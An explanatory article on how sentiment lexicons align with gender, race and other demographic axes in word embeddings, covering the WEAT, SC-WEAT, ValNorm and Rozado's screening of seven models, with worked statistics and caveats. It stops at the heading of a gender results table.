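# How sentiment words align with gender and other demographic axes in word embeddings

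## Word vectors, sentiment lexicons and demographic axes

A word embedding is a table or model that gives each word a vector, usually a list of a few hundred numbers, so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. Programs that search, sort or classify text often take these vectors as input. Because the vectors are learned from text people wrote, they also reflect how people write about one another. In many embeddings, for instance, *nurse* lies closer to *she* than *engineer* does.

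A demographic axis is a line through the vector space from words for one social group to words for another, such as from words for men to words for women. Every word in the vocabulary has a position along this line, and pleasant words may tend to sit toward one end and unpleasant words toward the other. The lean of the axis is the strength of that tendency, computed as the correlation between the words' sentiment labels and their positions. Lean is an intrinsic measure because it concerns only the vectors, whereas extrinsic measures concern what a system built on them does. A lean does not by itself establish that such a system treats anyone badly.

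Researchers developed these methods on static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. In contextual embeddings, such as those inside large language models, a word's vector changes with the sentence around it. The arithmetic is easier to follow with static embeddings.

### How text becomes vectors

The best-known static method, word2vec, dates from 2013. A small neural network reads a corpus through a sliding window and learns to predict words from their neighbours. *The Geometry of Culture* (Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans, 2018) describes two versions. The continuous bag-of-words version predicts the middle word from the words around it, and the skip-gram version predicts the surrounding words from the middle one. Windows of about eight words have given the most consistent results.

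In the usual form of skip-gram training, each word $w$ has a vector $v_w$, and each word has a second vector $u_c$ for its role as a neighbour. The vectors start out random. When the program finds word $w$ next to neighbour $c$, it makes the update

$$v_w \leftarrow v_w + \eta\,\bigl(1-\sigma(v_w\cdot u_c)\bigr)\,u_c$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The update moves $v_w$ a little toward $u_c$, and moves it less if the two already agree. For neighbours drawn at random the program makes the opposite move. After billions of such steps, words that have received similar pushes point in similar directions. Two words need never meet for this to happen. *Doctor* and *lawyer* can end up close together because both occur near *work* and *job*, Kozlowski and colleagues point out, even if no text contains both.

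GloVe, a second method, counts how often each pair of words occurs together across the whole corpus, then fits vectors whose dot products, plus an offset for each word, approximate the logarithms of those counts. FastText builds a word's vector from pieces of its spelling. Rozado (2020), in *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, gives the example of *mouse*, whose vector is the sum of vectors for fragments such as *mou*, *ous* and *use*. This lets fastText produce a vector for a word absent from its training text. It also means that words with shared spelling have related vectors by construction, which matters for the statistics of large word lists.

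The standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Most researchers first scale every vector to length 1, and then the cosine is simply the dot product. Intuitions from two dimensions mislead here. In 300 dimensions two randomly chosen directions are almost always close to perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.06 either way, so a cosine of 0.12 is already something. (This is only a rough guide, since trained vectors do not spread evenly in all directions.)

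Two words have a high cosine similarity when they appear in similar contexts, even if their meanings are opposed. *Good* and *bad* fit into many of the same sentences and can lie quite close together, so pleasantness has to be measured along the direction of the difference between pleasant and unpleasant words. A word's frequency also affects its vector, which can distort sentiment scores for rare names.

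### Valence and the word lists

Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant people judge a word's meaning to be. The idea that it is a basic dimension of meaning owes much to the psychologist Charles Osgood. In the 1950s, he asked people to rate words on scales between opposites. For example, they rated *dictator* on a scale from *smooth* to *rough*. Three factors accounted for much of the variation in the answers, and Osgood named them evaluation (good or bad), potency (powerful or weak) and activity (lively or sluggish). Evaluation corresponds to what psychologists now call valence, and the other two correspond roughly to dominance and arousal.

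Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019) note in the journal version of *The Geometry of Culture* that this finding has limits. When Osgood's group deliberately chose scales unrelated in meaning, the three factors captured relatively little of the variance. Osgood concluded that the method picked up the emotional side of meaning and missed much of the rest. A sentiment lexicon, which is a list of words with labels or ratings for valence, has the same limitation.

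Researchers often use several such lexicons to study embeddings. The shortest comes from *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), which introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). The lexicon's words come from the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words into paired categories.

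| Lexicon | Words | Type of label |
|---|---|---|
| WEAT list | 50 | Pleasant or unpleasant, 25 of each |
| ANEW (Affective Norms for English Words, 1999) | 1,034 | Mean ratings of valence, arousal and dominance, from 1 to 9 |
| Harvard General Inquirer IV-4 | 3,623 | Positive or negative |
| Warriner norms (2013) | 13,915 | Mean ratings of valence, arousal and dominance, from 1 to 9 |
| NRC VAD (2018) | 20,000 | Scores for valence, arousal and dominance |

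The rated lists agree closely on the words they share. The ANEW list, the Warriner norms and a 1986 set of 399 words have 381 words in common, and their mean valence ratings for those words correlate at 0.97 or higher between any two lists. The raters were college students in the older studies and online workers in the newest. Disagreement about which words are pleasant is therefore not a serious problem for English, at least when one averages over many raters.

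Bellezza, Greenwald and Banaji (1986) began their norms with 1,545 words that they expected most people to find pleasant or unpleasant. This is a sensible way to find strongly charged words, but a list with few neutral words will generally give a larger correlation with any valence-related quantity than a sample of ordinary vocabulary would.

Giving a word a single label also ignores its other senses. The General Inquirer has 4,206 annotations for 3,623 words because some words have an entry for each sense. *Fun*, for example, is positive when it means enjoyment but negative in *making fun* of someone. A static embedding has only one vector for *fun*, so Rozado kept the label of the most common sense, which is positive.

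Stańczak and Augenstein (2021) object in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* that sentiment picks up hostile bias but misses subtler kinds. Their example is *attractive*, a positive word whose association with women in an embedding can still harm them if it comes at the expense of words such as *professional*. Lexicons that also rate dominance help, because the words associated with a group can be pleasant but weak. The lexicons in the survey are all English, and any lexicon covers only the words it lists and assumes that each keeps its meaning across contexts.

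### Building a gender axis

Kozlowski and colleagues developed the general method of cultural axes, for class and race as well as gender. It grew out of the observation that in word2vec, the vector for *king*, minus *man*, plus *woman*, lands near *queen*. The difference *woman* minus *man* must therefore be roughly a step toward femininity. Other pairs, such as *she* minus *he*, should point in roughly the same direction, and an average over many pairs should be more stable than any single one.

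Rozado uses a close variant that starts with two poles, the sets of words that define the ends of the axis. With all word vectors scaled to length 1, the method works as follows.

1. Add up the vectors for the male words, such as *man* and *men*, and scale the sum to length 1. Call the result $m$.
2. Do the same for the female words, such as *woman* and *women*, to get $f$.
3. Subtract: $f-m$ points from the male pole toward the female pole.
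4. Scale the difference to length 1, which gives the axis $g=(f-m)/\lVert f-m\rVert$.
5. Project each word of interest onto the axis. Its position is the dot product $p(w)=w\cdot g$.

A positive position means that the word sits toward the female end, and a negative position toward the male end. This sign convention varies between papers. The 2018 version of *The Geometry of Culture* subtracts *woman* from *man*, so a positive number in that paper means masculine.

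The two methods are nearly the same. The average of a set of differences equals the difference of the averages, so how male and female words are paired doesn't affect the result as long as the same words are used. Rozado also scales each pole before the subtraction, which keeps a pole of tightly clustered words from outweighing a pole of scattered ones.

Kozlowski and colleagues compared positions on embedding axes with ratings from 398 Americans, who scored 59 items, including occupations, foods, sports and first names, on scales from 0 to 100. Depending on the embedding, the correlations were 0.76 to 0.90 for gender and 0.53 to 0.58 for class. For race they ranged from 0.27 to 0.75, probably in part because *black* and *white* are also words for colours. A gender axis is therefore a fairly good measure of people's associations, while a race axis built the same way can be a poor one. A word's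 weak lean on a race axis may only mean that the axis doesn't capture race well.

Kozlowski and colleagues also compared the embedding's good–bad axis with human ratings of 349 words, which psychologists published in 1958. Using vectors from books of the 1950s, they found a correlation above 0.60, so text alone contains a good deal of information about which words people find pleasant.

### A lean worked out by hand

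Suppose a lexicon has just four words, *kind* and *honest* with the label +1, and *cruel* and *dirty* with the label −1. Suppose their positions on the gender axis, with the female end positive, are as follows. (The numbers are invented.)

| Word | Label | Position | Rank of position |
|---|---|---|---|
| *kind* | +1 | 0.12 | 4 |
| *honest* | +1 | 0.02 | 3 |
| *dirty* | −1 | 0.00 | 2 |
| *cruel* | −1 | −0.06 | 1 |

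The positive words average 0.07 and the negative words −0.03, so the means differ by 0.10. To turn this into a Pearson correlation, take each position's distance from the overall mean of 0.02. The distances are 0.10, 0.00, −0.02 and −0.08, and their squares add up to 0.0168. The labels already average zero, and their squares add up to 4. Multiplying each label by its word's distance and adding gives 0.20. The correlation is therefore

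$$r=\frac{0.20}{\sqrt{0.0168\times 4}}\approx 0.77$$

Spearman's correlation does the same calculation on ranks. The two positive labels tie at rank 3.5, and the two negative labels tie at 1.5. The result is about 0.89, which is higher than the Pearson figure because ranks don't reflect how close *honest* and *dirty* are. This is the highest value possible with two positive and two negative labels, since the ties rule out a perfect 1. In a long list with equal numbers of positive and negative words, the maximum is about 0.87.

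Rozado reports Spearman correlations, on the ground that they assume less about how the data are distributed, and finds that Pearson correlations give similar results. For an algebraic comparison with the WEAT, the Pearson version is the convenient one. With two-valued labels it can be written

$$r=\frac{M_+-M_-}{\sigma}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

where $M_+$ and $M_-$ are the mean positions of the positive and negative words, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the positions over the whole lexicon, and $q$ is the share of positive words. In the example, $\sigma$ is about 0.065, so the means lie 1.54 standard deviations apart. With $q$ at one half, the square root is one half as well, which gives 0.77 again.

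### The WEAT and its single-word version

The WEAT takes four sets of words. Let $X$ be words for women and $Y$ an equal number of words for men, and let $A$ be pleasant words and $B$ unpleasant ones. Any word $w$ then gets an association score, its average cosine with the pleasant words minus its average cosine with the unpleasant words:

$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

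The effect size compares the average score of the two groups, in units of the standard deviation of the scores over all the group words:

$$d=\frac{\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname*{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname*{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w,A,B)}$$

The score is easy to misread because it compares the two groups with each other and pleasant words with unpleasant ones. A large positive $d$ means that the women's words lean toward the pleasant words more than the men's words do. Both groups may still be closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones, or both may be closer to the unpleasant ones.

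Caliskan and colleagues also introduced a test for one word at a time, which they called the Word Embedding Factual Association Test. Later researchers know it as the single-category WEAT, or SC-WEAT:

$$d(w,A,B)=\frac{\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)}{\operatorname*{std}_{z\in A\cup B}\cos(w,z)}$$

They used it with male and female words as $A$ and $B$ to score how strongly occupations and first names are tied to one gender. With pleasant and unpleasant words as $A$ and $B$, the same formula estimates a word's valence.

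The WEAT tests significance by splitting the same group words into equal halves in other ways. If the division into women's and men's words made no difference, these splits should often produce a gap as large as the real one. The p-value is the proportion of splits that produce a larger gap. In practice, according to the supplementary materials for *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, Caliskan's code drew 100,000 random splits, fitted a normal curve to the results and read the p-value from the curve's tail. This can make a p-value look more exact than it is. Two sets of eight words allow only 12,870 splits, so a p-value of one in a million for sets of that size must come from the fitted curve rather than from counting splits.

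### The same dot product underneath

Rozado describes the WEAT and the lexicon method as "algebraically similar", although the WEAT averages cosines between sets of words, while the lexicon method builds an axis and computes a correlation. A few lines of algebra show how similar they are.

With vectors of length 1, a cosine is a dot product, and the average of several dot products with the same word is the dot product with the average vector. Write $\bar a$ for the average of the pleasant words' vectors and $\bar b$ for the average of the unpleasant ones. The association score becomes

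$$s(w,A,B)=w\cdot(\bar a-\bar b)$$

which is simply $w$'s position along a valence direction, up to a constant scale. Averaging over the women's words and the men's words, and subtracting, gives the numerator of the WEAT:

$$\text{WEAT numerator}=(\bar x-\bar y)\cdot(\bar a-\bar b)$$

In the lexicon method, let $A$ and $B$ be the positive and negative words of the lexicon. The mean position of the positive words is $\bar a\cdot g$ and that of the negative words is $\bar b\cdot g$, so that

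$$M_+-M_-=g\cdot(\bar a-\bar b)$$

Each expression is a dot product of a group direction with a valence direction. The directions $\bar x-\bar y$ and $g$ differ only in scaling. If the average vectors of the two groups have the same length, $g$ is exactly $\bar x-\bar y$ shrunk or stretched to length 1, and

$$M_+-M_-=\frac{\text{WEAT numerator}}{\lVert\bar x-\bar y\rVert}$$

If the lengths differ, scaling each pole first tilts the axis somewhat. The lengths differ when one group's words are more scattered than the other's, because the average of scattered vectors is short. Apart from this tilt, the two methods will agree on which group's words lie closer to the pleasant side if they use the same group and sentiment words. When published results on the same embedding disagree in sign, the difference probably comes from the choice of words.

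### Two different yardsticks

The WEAT and the correlation agree only in their numerators. The WEAT divides by the spread of scores across the group words, while the correlation divides by the spread of positions across the lexicon words, and these two spreads have no fixed relationship.

In an invented example, two women's names have association scores of 0.06 and 0.05, and two men's names have scores of 0.03 and 0.02. All four names are closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones. The group averages differ by 0.03 and the standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.016, so $d$ is about 1.9, close to its maximum of 2. If the distance between the two groups' average vectors is 0.6, the lexicon's positive and negative words differ in mean position on the gender axis by 0.03/0.6, or 0.05. If the lexicon has equal numbers of positive and negative words, and their positions have a standard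 deviation of 0.10, the correlation is 0.25. The same vectors therefore give both an effect size near the maximum and a modest correlation.

Converting $d$ to a correlation does not make it comparable to the 0.25. For groups of equal size, half of $d$ is the correlation between a name's gender and its pleasantness, here 0.95 across four names. The 0.25 is the correlation between a sentiment word's label and its gender position, across thousands of words. The proper counterpart to the lean is the SC-WEAT, because the lean is an SC-WEAT score for the axis as a whole. Replacing the single word $w$ with the axis $g$ in the SC-WEAT formula gives exactly $(M_+-M_-)/\sigma$, and multiplying this by $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ gives the correlation.

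Dividing by the spread of the group words can make $d$ large even when the difference between the groups is tiny. With one word on each side, $d$ is always 2 or −2, however small the difference, because the standard deviation of two numbers is half the distance between them. Small, homogeneous groups can produce large values of $d$ in much the same way. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) advises caution with WEAT results, citing a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias.

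The significance tests differ too. The WEAT shuffles the group words to test whether an arbitrary division of them could produce the gap. The usual test of a correlation treats the lexicon words as the sample and holds the axis fixed, so it doesn't account for how a different choice of pole words might have changed the axis's direction. The WEAT's test likewise doesn't account for the choice of pleasant and unpleasant words.

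### What a small p-value is worth

With a big lexicon almost any lean is statistically significant. The standard test for a correlation $r$ over $n$ independent words uses

$$t=r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

For the 3,623 words of the General Inquirer and a correlation of 0.05, $t$ is about 3.0 and the two-sided p-value is about 0.003. Yet sentiment labels account for only 0.25% of the variance in the words' positions ($r^2 = 0.0025$). If positive and negative words are equally common and their positions roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen positive word lies further toward the favoured end than a randomly chosen negative word about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

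The WEAT list has the opposite problem because it contains only fifty words. At that size, a correlation of 0.05 has a p-value of about 0.7, and only correlations beyond roughly 0.28 pass the usual 5% threshold. A study with fifty sentiment words can therefore miss a moderate association, while a study with thousands will find a negligible one statistically significant. Rozado, who screens seven embedding models, applies a conservative correction for multiple comparisons and notes that the p-values are often still extremely small because the lexicon is so large. The correction accounts for the number of tests but not the size of the effects, which has to be judged from the correlation itself.

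Even the p-value of 0.003 is too low, because it treats the 3,623 words as independent observations when many of them are related. *Love*, *loving*, *lovely* and *beloved* appear in similar contexts, have similar vectors and carry the same label, so one fact about how people write can be counted four times. In fastText, shared fragments of spelling make the vectors of such words even more similar. Nobody can look up how many independent words a lexicon is equivalent to, but if the General Inquirer were equivalent to 500, the same correlation of 0.05 would have a p-value of about 0.26. A fairer test would keep related words together, for example by resampling whole word families instead of single words.

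## The first tests with fifty pleasant and unpleasant words

Psychologists had been measuring associations between social groups and pleasantness for almost twenty years before anyone looked for them in word vectors. Their main tool was the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues introduced in 1998. Participants use two keys to sort words into categories as fast as possible. In one round, flowers share a key with pleasant words, and insects share the other with unpleasant words. Another round swaps the pairings. Most people are faster with the first arrangement, and psychologists treat the difference in speed as a sign of how closely people link flowers with pleasantness.

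In a paper published in *Science* in April 2017, Caliskan and colleagues adapted this test to word vectors by replacing reaction time with cosine similarity. The resulting test, the WEAT, uses word lists and an embedding instead of participants.

### From people to words

Caliskan and colleagues took all their word lists from published psychological studies, so they could not pick words that favoured a particular result. They used several words for each concept because single words are unreliable. *Fly*, for example, is on the insect list but is also a verb. The 25 pleasant words include *love*, *peace* and *laughter*, but also *diamond* and *diploma*. The 25 unpleasant words include *hatred* and *grief*, but also *divorce* and *jail*. The lists therefore mix words for feelings with words for things that most people like or dislike.

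They used GloVe word vectors that GloVe's creators had already trained on 840 billion tokens (roughly, words) of web text. They wanted to find the associations that real applications would contain, and training their own vectors would have meant making more choices.

The WEAT reports an effect size and a p-value, as the IAT does, but calculates them across words instead of people. When 32 people took the flower and insect IAT, the effect size was 1.35. The WEAT's effect size for the same comparison is 1.50, calculated across fifty words. An embedding combines the writing of millions of people into one set of vectors, which don't show how much those people differ. The 1.50 therefore doesn't mean that the association is stronger in text than in people, and a small p-value doesn't mean that many writers share it.

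### Flowers, insects and names

The first test compared flowers and insects because nearly everyone agrees about which are more pleasant, and the comparison harms nobody. If the method had failed on this test, its results for people would have meant little. The table gives the results of the tests that used pleasant and unpleasant words, first in GloVe and then in a word2vec embedding trained on Google News. A positive $d$ means that the group named first is closer to the pleasant words, and $d$ can be at most 2. All the p-values except 0.57 are upper bounds.

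| Comparison | Words per group | Pleasant / unpleasant words | GloVe: $d$ ($p$) | word2vec: $d$ ($p$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | 25 | 25 / 25 | 1.50 (10⁻⁷) | 1.54 (10⁻⁷) |
| Musical instruments and weapons | 25 | 25 / 25 | 1.53 (10⁻⁷) | 1.63 (10⁻⁸) |
| European American and African American names, from the IAT | 32 | 25 / 25 | 1.41 (10⁻⁸) | 0.58 (10⁻²) |
| European American and African American names, from a hiring study | 16 (word2vec: 18) | 25 / 25 | 1.50 (10⁻⁴) | 1.24 (10⁻³) |
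| The same names with a shorter sentiment list | 16 (word2vec: 18) | 8 / 8 | 1.28 (10⁻³) | 0.72 (10⁻²) |
| Young and old people's names | 8 | 8 / 8 | 1.21 (10⁻²) | −0.08 (0.57) |

The race test began with fifty names for each group. Eighteen of the African American names were too rare in the GloVe data, so Caliskan and colleagues dropped them, along with eighteen European American names chosen at random. The unpleasant list had *bomb* and *evil* in place of *agony* and *prison*. European American names such as *Brad* and *Emily* were closer to the pleasant words than African American names such as *Jamal* and *Lakisha*.

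In the hiring study, a field experiment reported in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés in answer to 1,300 job advertisements, varying only the names. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview. Caliskan and colleagues regard the match between these names and their pleasantness scores as further evidence that implicit bias helps to explain the gap. This evidence is weak, because the calculation includes no employers' decisions and assumes that closeness to pleasant words can stand in for an invitation to interview.

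The age test used only eight young names, such as *Tiffany* and *Joey*, and eight old ones, such as *Gertrude* and *Mortimer*. The young names were closer to the pleasant words in GloVe, but not in word2vec. Caliskan and colleagues point to the small number of names and to their rarity in the Google News text, which is roughly a tenth the size of the GloVe corpus.

Changing the embedding barely affected the results for ordinary words. The effect size changed by 0.04 for flowers and insects and by 0.10 for instruments and weapons, but by 0.83 for the names from the race IAT and by 1.29 for the names of young and old people. Google's *Text embedding models contain bias* (2018) also reports WEAT results for several embedding models, all of which show the expected associations for flowers, insects, instruments and weapons. Expected results for ordinary words therefore don't guarantee that results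 for people will be stable across embeddings. In Caliskan's two embeddings, the race result kept the same direction in all three versions of the test, but its size changed.

The WEAT score is relative, so the 1.41 for race also does not show which group's names account for it. Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, show algebraically that a WEAT between two groups combines four associations, one for each pairing of a group with a set of attribute words.

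Even a purely relative difference can affect a program's output. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an early draft of the *Science* paper, describes a deliberately crude program that rates film reviews by adding up the valence of each word. A sentence that mentions an actor with a European American name scores higher than the same sentence with an African American name, although the opinion of the film is identical.

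None of the 2017 tests compared men and women on pleasantness. In the gender tests, which used other attributes, male names were closer to career words and female names were closer to family words, with an effect size of 1.81. Because *career* and *family* are both fairly pleasant words, this result about stereotyped roles provides little evidence about sentiment.

### Larger word lists and a first look at gender

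In *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018) replaced the short attribute lists with categories from LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a dictionary that psychologists use to count kinds of words in text. They used its positive and negative emotion categories in place of the pleasant and unpleasant words, and scored each name by its cosine similarity to each category's average vector. They also used a different GloVe embedding, trained on Wikipedia and newswire text.

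After both changes, European American names were still more positive than African American names. Both groups' names were closer to positive than to negative emotion words, so the racial difference in this embedding was one of degree. This partly resolves a question that the WEAT leaves open, because the method keeps the positive and negative scores separate. Closeness to positive words may be normal for names. Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, collected human ratings of about 100,000 words in ten languages and found a tilt toward positive words in all ten.

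For gender, Sutton and colleagues started with the eight male and eight female names from the career and family test. Both sets were positive, the male names slightly more so. The researchers then repeated the comparison with a much longer list of baby names and found no clear difference. The paper isn't entirely consistent about this, since a later passage has male names slightly ahead on the longer list too, and the conclusion mentions a slight male advantage without qualification. The comparison appears as plots, with no effect size or p-value, so readers can't tell which account is right, though any difference was evidently small.

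The same thing happened with career and family words. The sixteen original names differed clearly by gender, but the longer list showed only minor differences. The original names, such as *John* and *Amy*, may be unusually typical of their groups. If so, an effect size based on eight names per gender overstates the difference between male and female names in general.

Sutton and colleagues also removed a gender direction, the difference between *himself* and *herself*, from every vector. This shrank the already small sentiment gap between male and female names by 27% for the short list and 40% for the long one. A sentiment difference between two sets of names need not lie along a gender axis built from pronouns, which is one reason tests on names and tests on axes can disagree.

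### Checking the valence scores against human ratings

All these tests depend on the assumption that closeness to pleasant words measures valence. Toney-Wails and Caliskan (2020) tested this assumption directly in *ValNorm Quantifies Semantics to Reveal Consistent Valence Biases Across Languages*, using a four-step procedure called ValNorm.

1. Take the words from a list that people have rated for pleasantness.
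2. Take the 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant IAT words as reference sets.
3. Give every rated word an SC-WEAT score against these two sets.
4. Compute the Pearson correlation between these scores and the human ratings.

For the 399 words that Bellezza and colleagues published in 1986, embedding scores correlated with human ratings at between 0.82 and 0.88 in seven English embedding sets. The sets came from four training methods and from varied sources, including Twitter, film subtitles and Google News. The human lists correlate with each other at 0.97 or higher on their 381 shared words, which is the ceiling for such figures. Squaring the correlations gives a fairer measure of the gap. The embedding scores account for about 67% to 77% of the variance in the ratings, while one human list accounts for at least 94% of the variance in another.

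The correlation of 0.88 is probably somewhat inflated, since the 1986 list has few neutral words. Two longer lists with more ordinary vocabulary gave lower correlations. Some words may also contribute to their own scores, because Greenwald's team chose the fifty reference words from the 1986 norms. A word's cosine with itself is 1, which contributes 0.04 to its average with the 25 words on its own side. Neither point changes the main result, that closeness to the pleasant words correlates well with human ratings.

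The result changes little with a smaller corpus. Toney-Wails and Caliskan trained embeddings on random samples of 89 million lines of film and television subtitles. Halving the corpus lowered the ValNorm correlation by 0.01, and cutting it further to a tenth of its full size lowered the correlation by another 0.03.

For other languages, native speakers checked translations of the fifty reference words, and the scores were compared with ratings by speakers of each language. The last column of the table shows how well those ratings agree with the English ones.

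| Language | Words tested | Embedding scores and human ratings | Human ratings and English ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 381 | 0.87 | – |
| Chinese | 269 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Portuguese | 381 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Spanish | 381 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| German | 370 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Polish | 375 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Turkish | 379 | 0.73 | 0.87 |

Turkish is lowest in both columns, so the vectors may not be the only cause of its weaker result. Across the 143 words common to all seven languages, people agreed most about words such as *terrific*, *loyal* and *hatred*, and least about *execution* and *party*. The last two each have more than one meaning, which may explain part of the disagreement.

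*Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) supports the idea of a shared valence direction using a different method. Valence directions in English, Polish and French embeddings were largely alike, especially in English and Polish. Some differences remained, but many word clusters in the French comparisons are hard to interpret because they consist of botanical terms, place names and other noise.

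Toney-Wails and Caliskan also ran ValNorm on embeddings of English text from each decade between 1800 and 1990. The correlations with the 1986 ratings stayed between 0.75 and 0.82. Words such as *love* and *murder* have evidently kept their valence for two centuries. The test covers only words that were common enough in the older texts to have vectors, and the result doesn't show that attitudes to any group of people were equally stable.

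### From ordinary words to social groups

ConceptNet Numberbatch, one of the seven English sets, scored 0.86 on ValNorm even though its developers had deliberately reduced its ethnic, religious and gender biases. Toney-Wails and Caliskan take this to mean that the valence of ordinary words is independent of social bias. If they are right, a high score on words like *rainbow* and *vomit* can't show whether an embedding places women's names or ethnic groups accurately, since embeddings that place them differently get much the same score.

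Precision is a further problem. Suppose that ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points on a nine-point scale. With a correlation of 0.88, the typical error in predicting a word's rating from its score is

$$2\sqrt{1-0.88^2}\approx 0.95$$

An error of about one point matters little when comparing words several points apart, such as *rainbow* and *vomit*, but two social groups may differ by much less. For two sets of eight names with errors that are independent from name to name, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of about 0.95 × √(2/8), or nearly half a point, so a real difference of that size would be easy to miss. More names would help if the errors were independent. But names from one group tend to share contexts and to be similarly common or rare, so they tend to share errors that do not average out.

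A group's score can also reflect the situations in which people mention it. *Patient* will often occur near *sickness* and *death*, which are both on the unpleasant list, even though few writers dislike patients. Grammar can also affect the score. When Toney-Wails and Caliskan ran a WEAT on gender and science in the seven languages, the effect sizes had a variance of 0.45, compared with 0.13 for flowers and insects and 0.09 for instruments and weapons. The Polish result ran against the usual stereotype because most of the science words on the Polish list are grammatically feminine. After the researchers removed the grammatical gender direction, the result moved toward the stereotype.

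The better check is to compare embeddings with what people say about other people. Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, had 247 Americans rate 57 identities, such as *nurse*, *senator* and *thug*, on seventeen dimensions. One of these was a scale from "bad, awful" to "good, nice", which is valence applied to people. On average the embeddings matched the survey closely, but the match was much better for some dimensions than for others, and the choice of dimension mattered more than the choice of method. The match was good for gender and weaker for race. An earlier study they cite found correlations of 0.65 for beliefs about gender and 0.15 for ethnicity.

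The good result for gender concerns whether people think of a nurse or a senator as male or female. It supports using a gender axis, but it doesn't show that embeddings capture how favourably people regard women and men. Joseph and Morgan also found that embeddings were most accurate for beliefs that are extreme and widely shared, such as the belief that thugs are bad. Their results give the least assurance for beliefs like small differences in sentiment between large, familiar groups.

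## Seventeen sentiment lexicons tested on seven embedding models

On 26 April 2019, Rozado searched four databases for papers on bias in word embeddings, found 28, and classified them based on their titles, abstracts and introductions. Twenty-six mentioned gender and 15 mentioned race or ethnicity. Nineteen described bias against women, and none considered that an embedding might be biased against men. Few mentioned age or religion, and none mentioned politics or sexual orientation.

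Some of the best-known evidence concerned occupations. An embedding that places *programmer* closer to *man* than to *woman* reflects a stereotype, but this doesn't show whether pleasant words in general are closer to words for men. Rozado tested this directly in the April 2020 *PLOS ONE* study, using thousands of sentiment words and eight kinds of social group. In most of the embeddings, pleasant words were on the whole closer to words for women.

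### Models, lexicons and check axes

Rozado used seven embeddings that other groups had trained and released. Two of them, the word2vec vectors from Google News and the larger GloVe set from web pages, are the ones Caliskan and colleagues used in 2017. The last column of the table gives each model's average score on nine standard quality tests, which measure how well it matches human judgments of word similarity or completes analogies.

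| Method | Training text | Size (billions of tokens) | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | Google News | 100 | 0.48 |
| GloVe | Wikipedia and newswire | 6 | 0.47 |
| GloVe | Twitter | 27 | 0.36 |
| GloVe | Web pages, smaller set | 42 | 0.49 |
| GloVe | Web pages, larger set | 840 | 0.49 |
| fastText | Web pages | 600 | 0.57 |
| fastText | Wikipedia, web pages and news | 16 | 0.58 |

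Lauscher and Glavaš (2019) pointed out in *Are We Consistently Biased?* that existing studies had not investigated whether biases are consistent across embedding models, types of text and languages. Rozado's selection covers various models and types of text, but only in English.

The main lexicon was the Harvard General Inquirer, with 3,623 words. Rozado then repeated the experiments with 16 others, including the 50-word WEAT list. The smallest has 38 adjectives for intelligent and dull people, taken from an online thesaurus, and the largest, VADER, has about 7,000 words. Some lexicons, such as AFINN, which rates words from −5 to +5, have graded ratings instead of two labels. Together the 17 lexicons contain 15,635 different words, of which 9,181 are negative.

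For each model and each pair of groups, Rozado built an axis, projected the lexicon onto it and computed the Spearman correlation between the words' sentiment labels and their positions on the axis. Rozado limited chance findings with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. A June 2019 preprint by Rozado lists 21 axes, which makes 147 tests on seven models, so the correction lowers a threshold of 0.01 to about 0.00007. With 3,623 words, any correlation stronger than about 0.07 in either direction still meets that threshold.

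To check that the method works, Rozado built four axes that each had a clearly pleasant end: death to life, disease to health, dictatorship to democracy, and malevolent to respectable historical figures. In the Google News model, the General Inquirer's positive words leaned toward the pleasant end of all four.

These checks establish that the method detects a lean when there is one. They don't establish how large a lean can arise on an axis with no social meaning, and the formula from the first section gives a rough idea of that. Take a random direction in 300 dimensions and a lexicon whose vectors have length 1 and spread evenly. The words' positions then have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{300}$. Let $D$ be the distance between the average positive vector and the average negative vector. The two mean positions will typically differ by $D/\sqrt{300}$, in one direction or the other.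 With equal numbers of positive and negative words, the typical size of the lean is

$$|r|\approx\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{D/\sqrt{300}}{1/\sqrt{300}}=\frac{D}{2}$$

If $D$ were 0.2, a meaningless axis would typically have a lean of about 0.1, which is enough to pass the Bonferroni threshold. The value 0.2 is only an illustration, and real embeddings are less tidy than this calculation assumes, but a significant lean of 0.1 may not be unusual. Comparing it with the leans of many axes between arbitrary sets of nouns would test this. The four check axes can't be used for this comparison because all of them have charged poles.

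### Gender

The table below gives Pearson correlations from Rozado's preprint for the General Inquirer and the WEAT list. The published paper uses some different pole words and Spearman correlations, which are much the same. A positive number means pleasant words lean toward the group named second.

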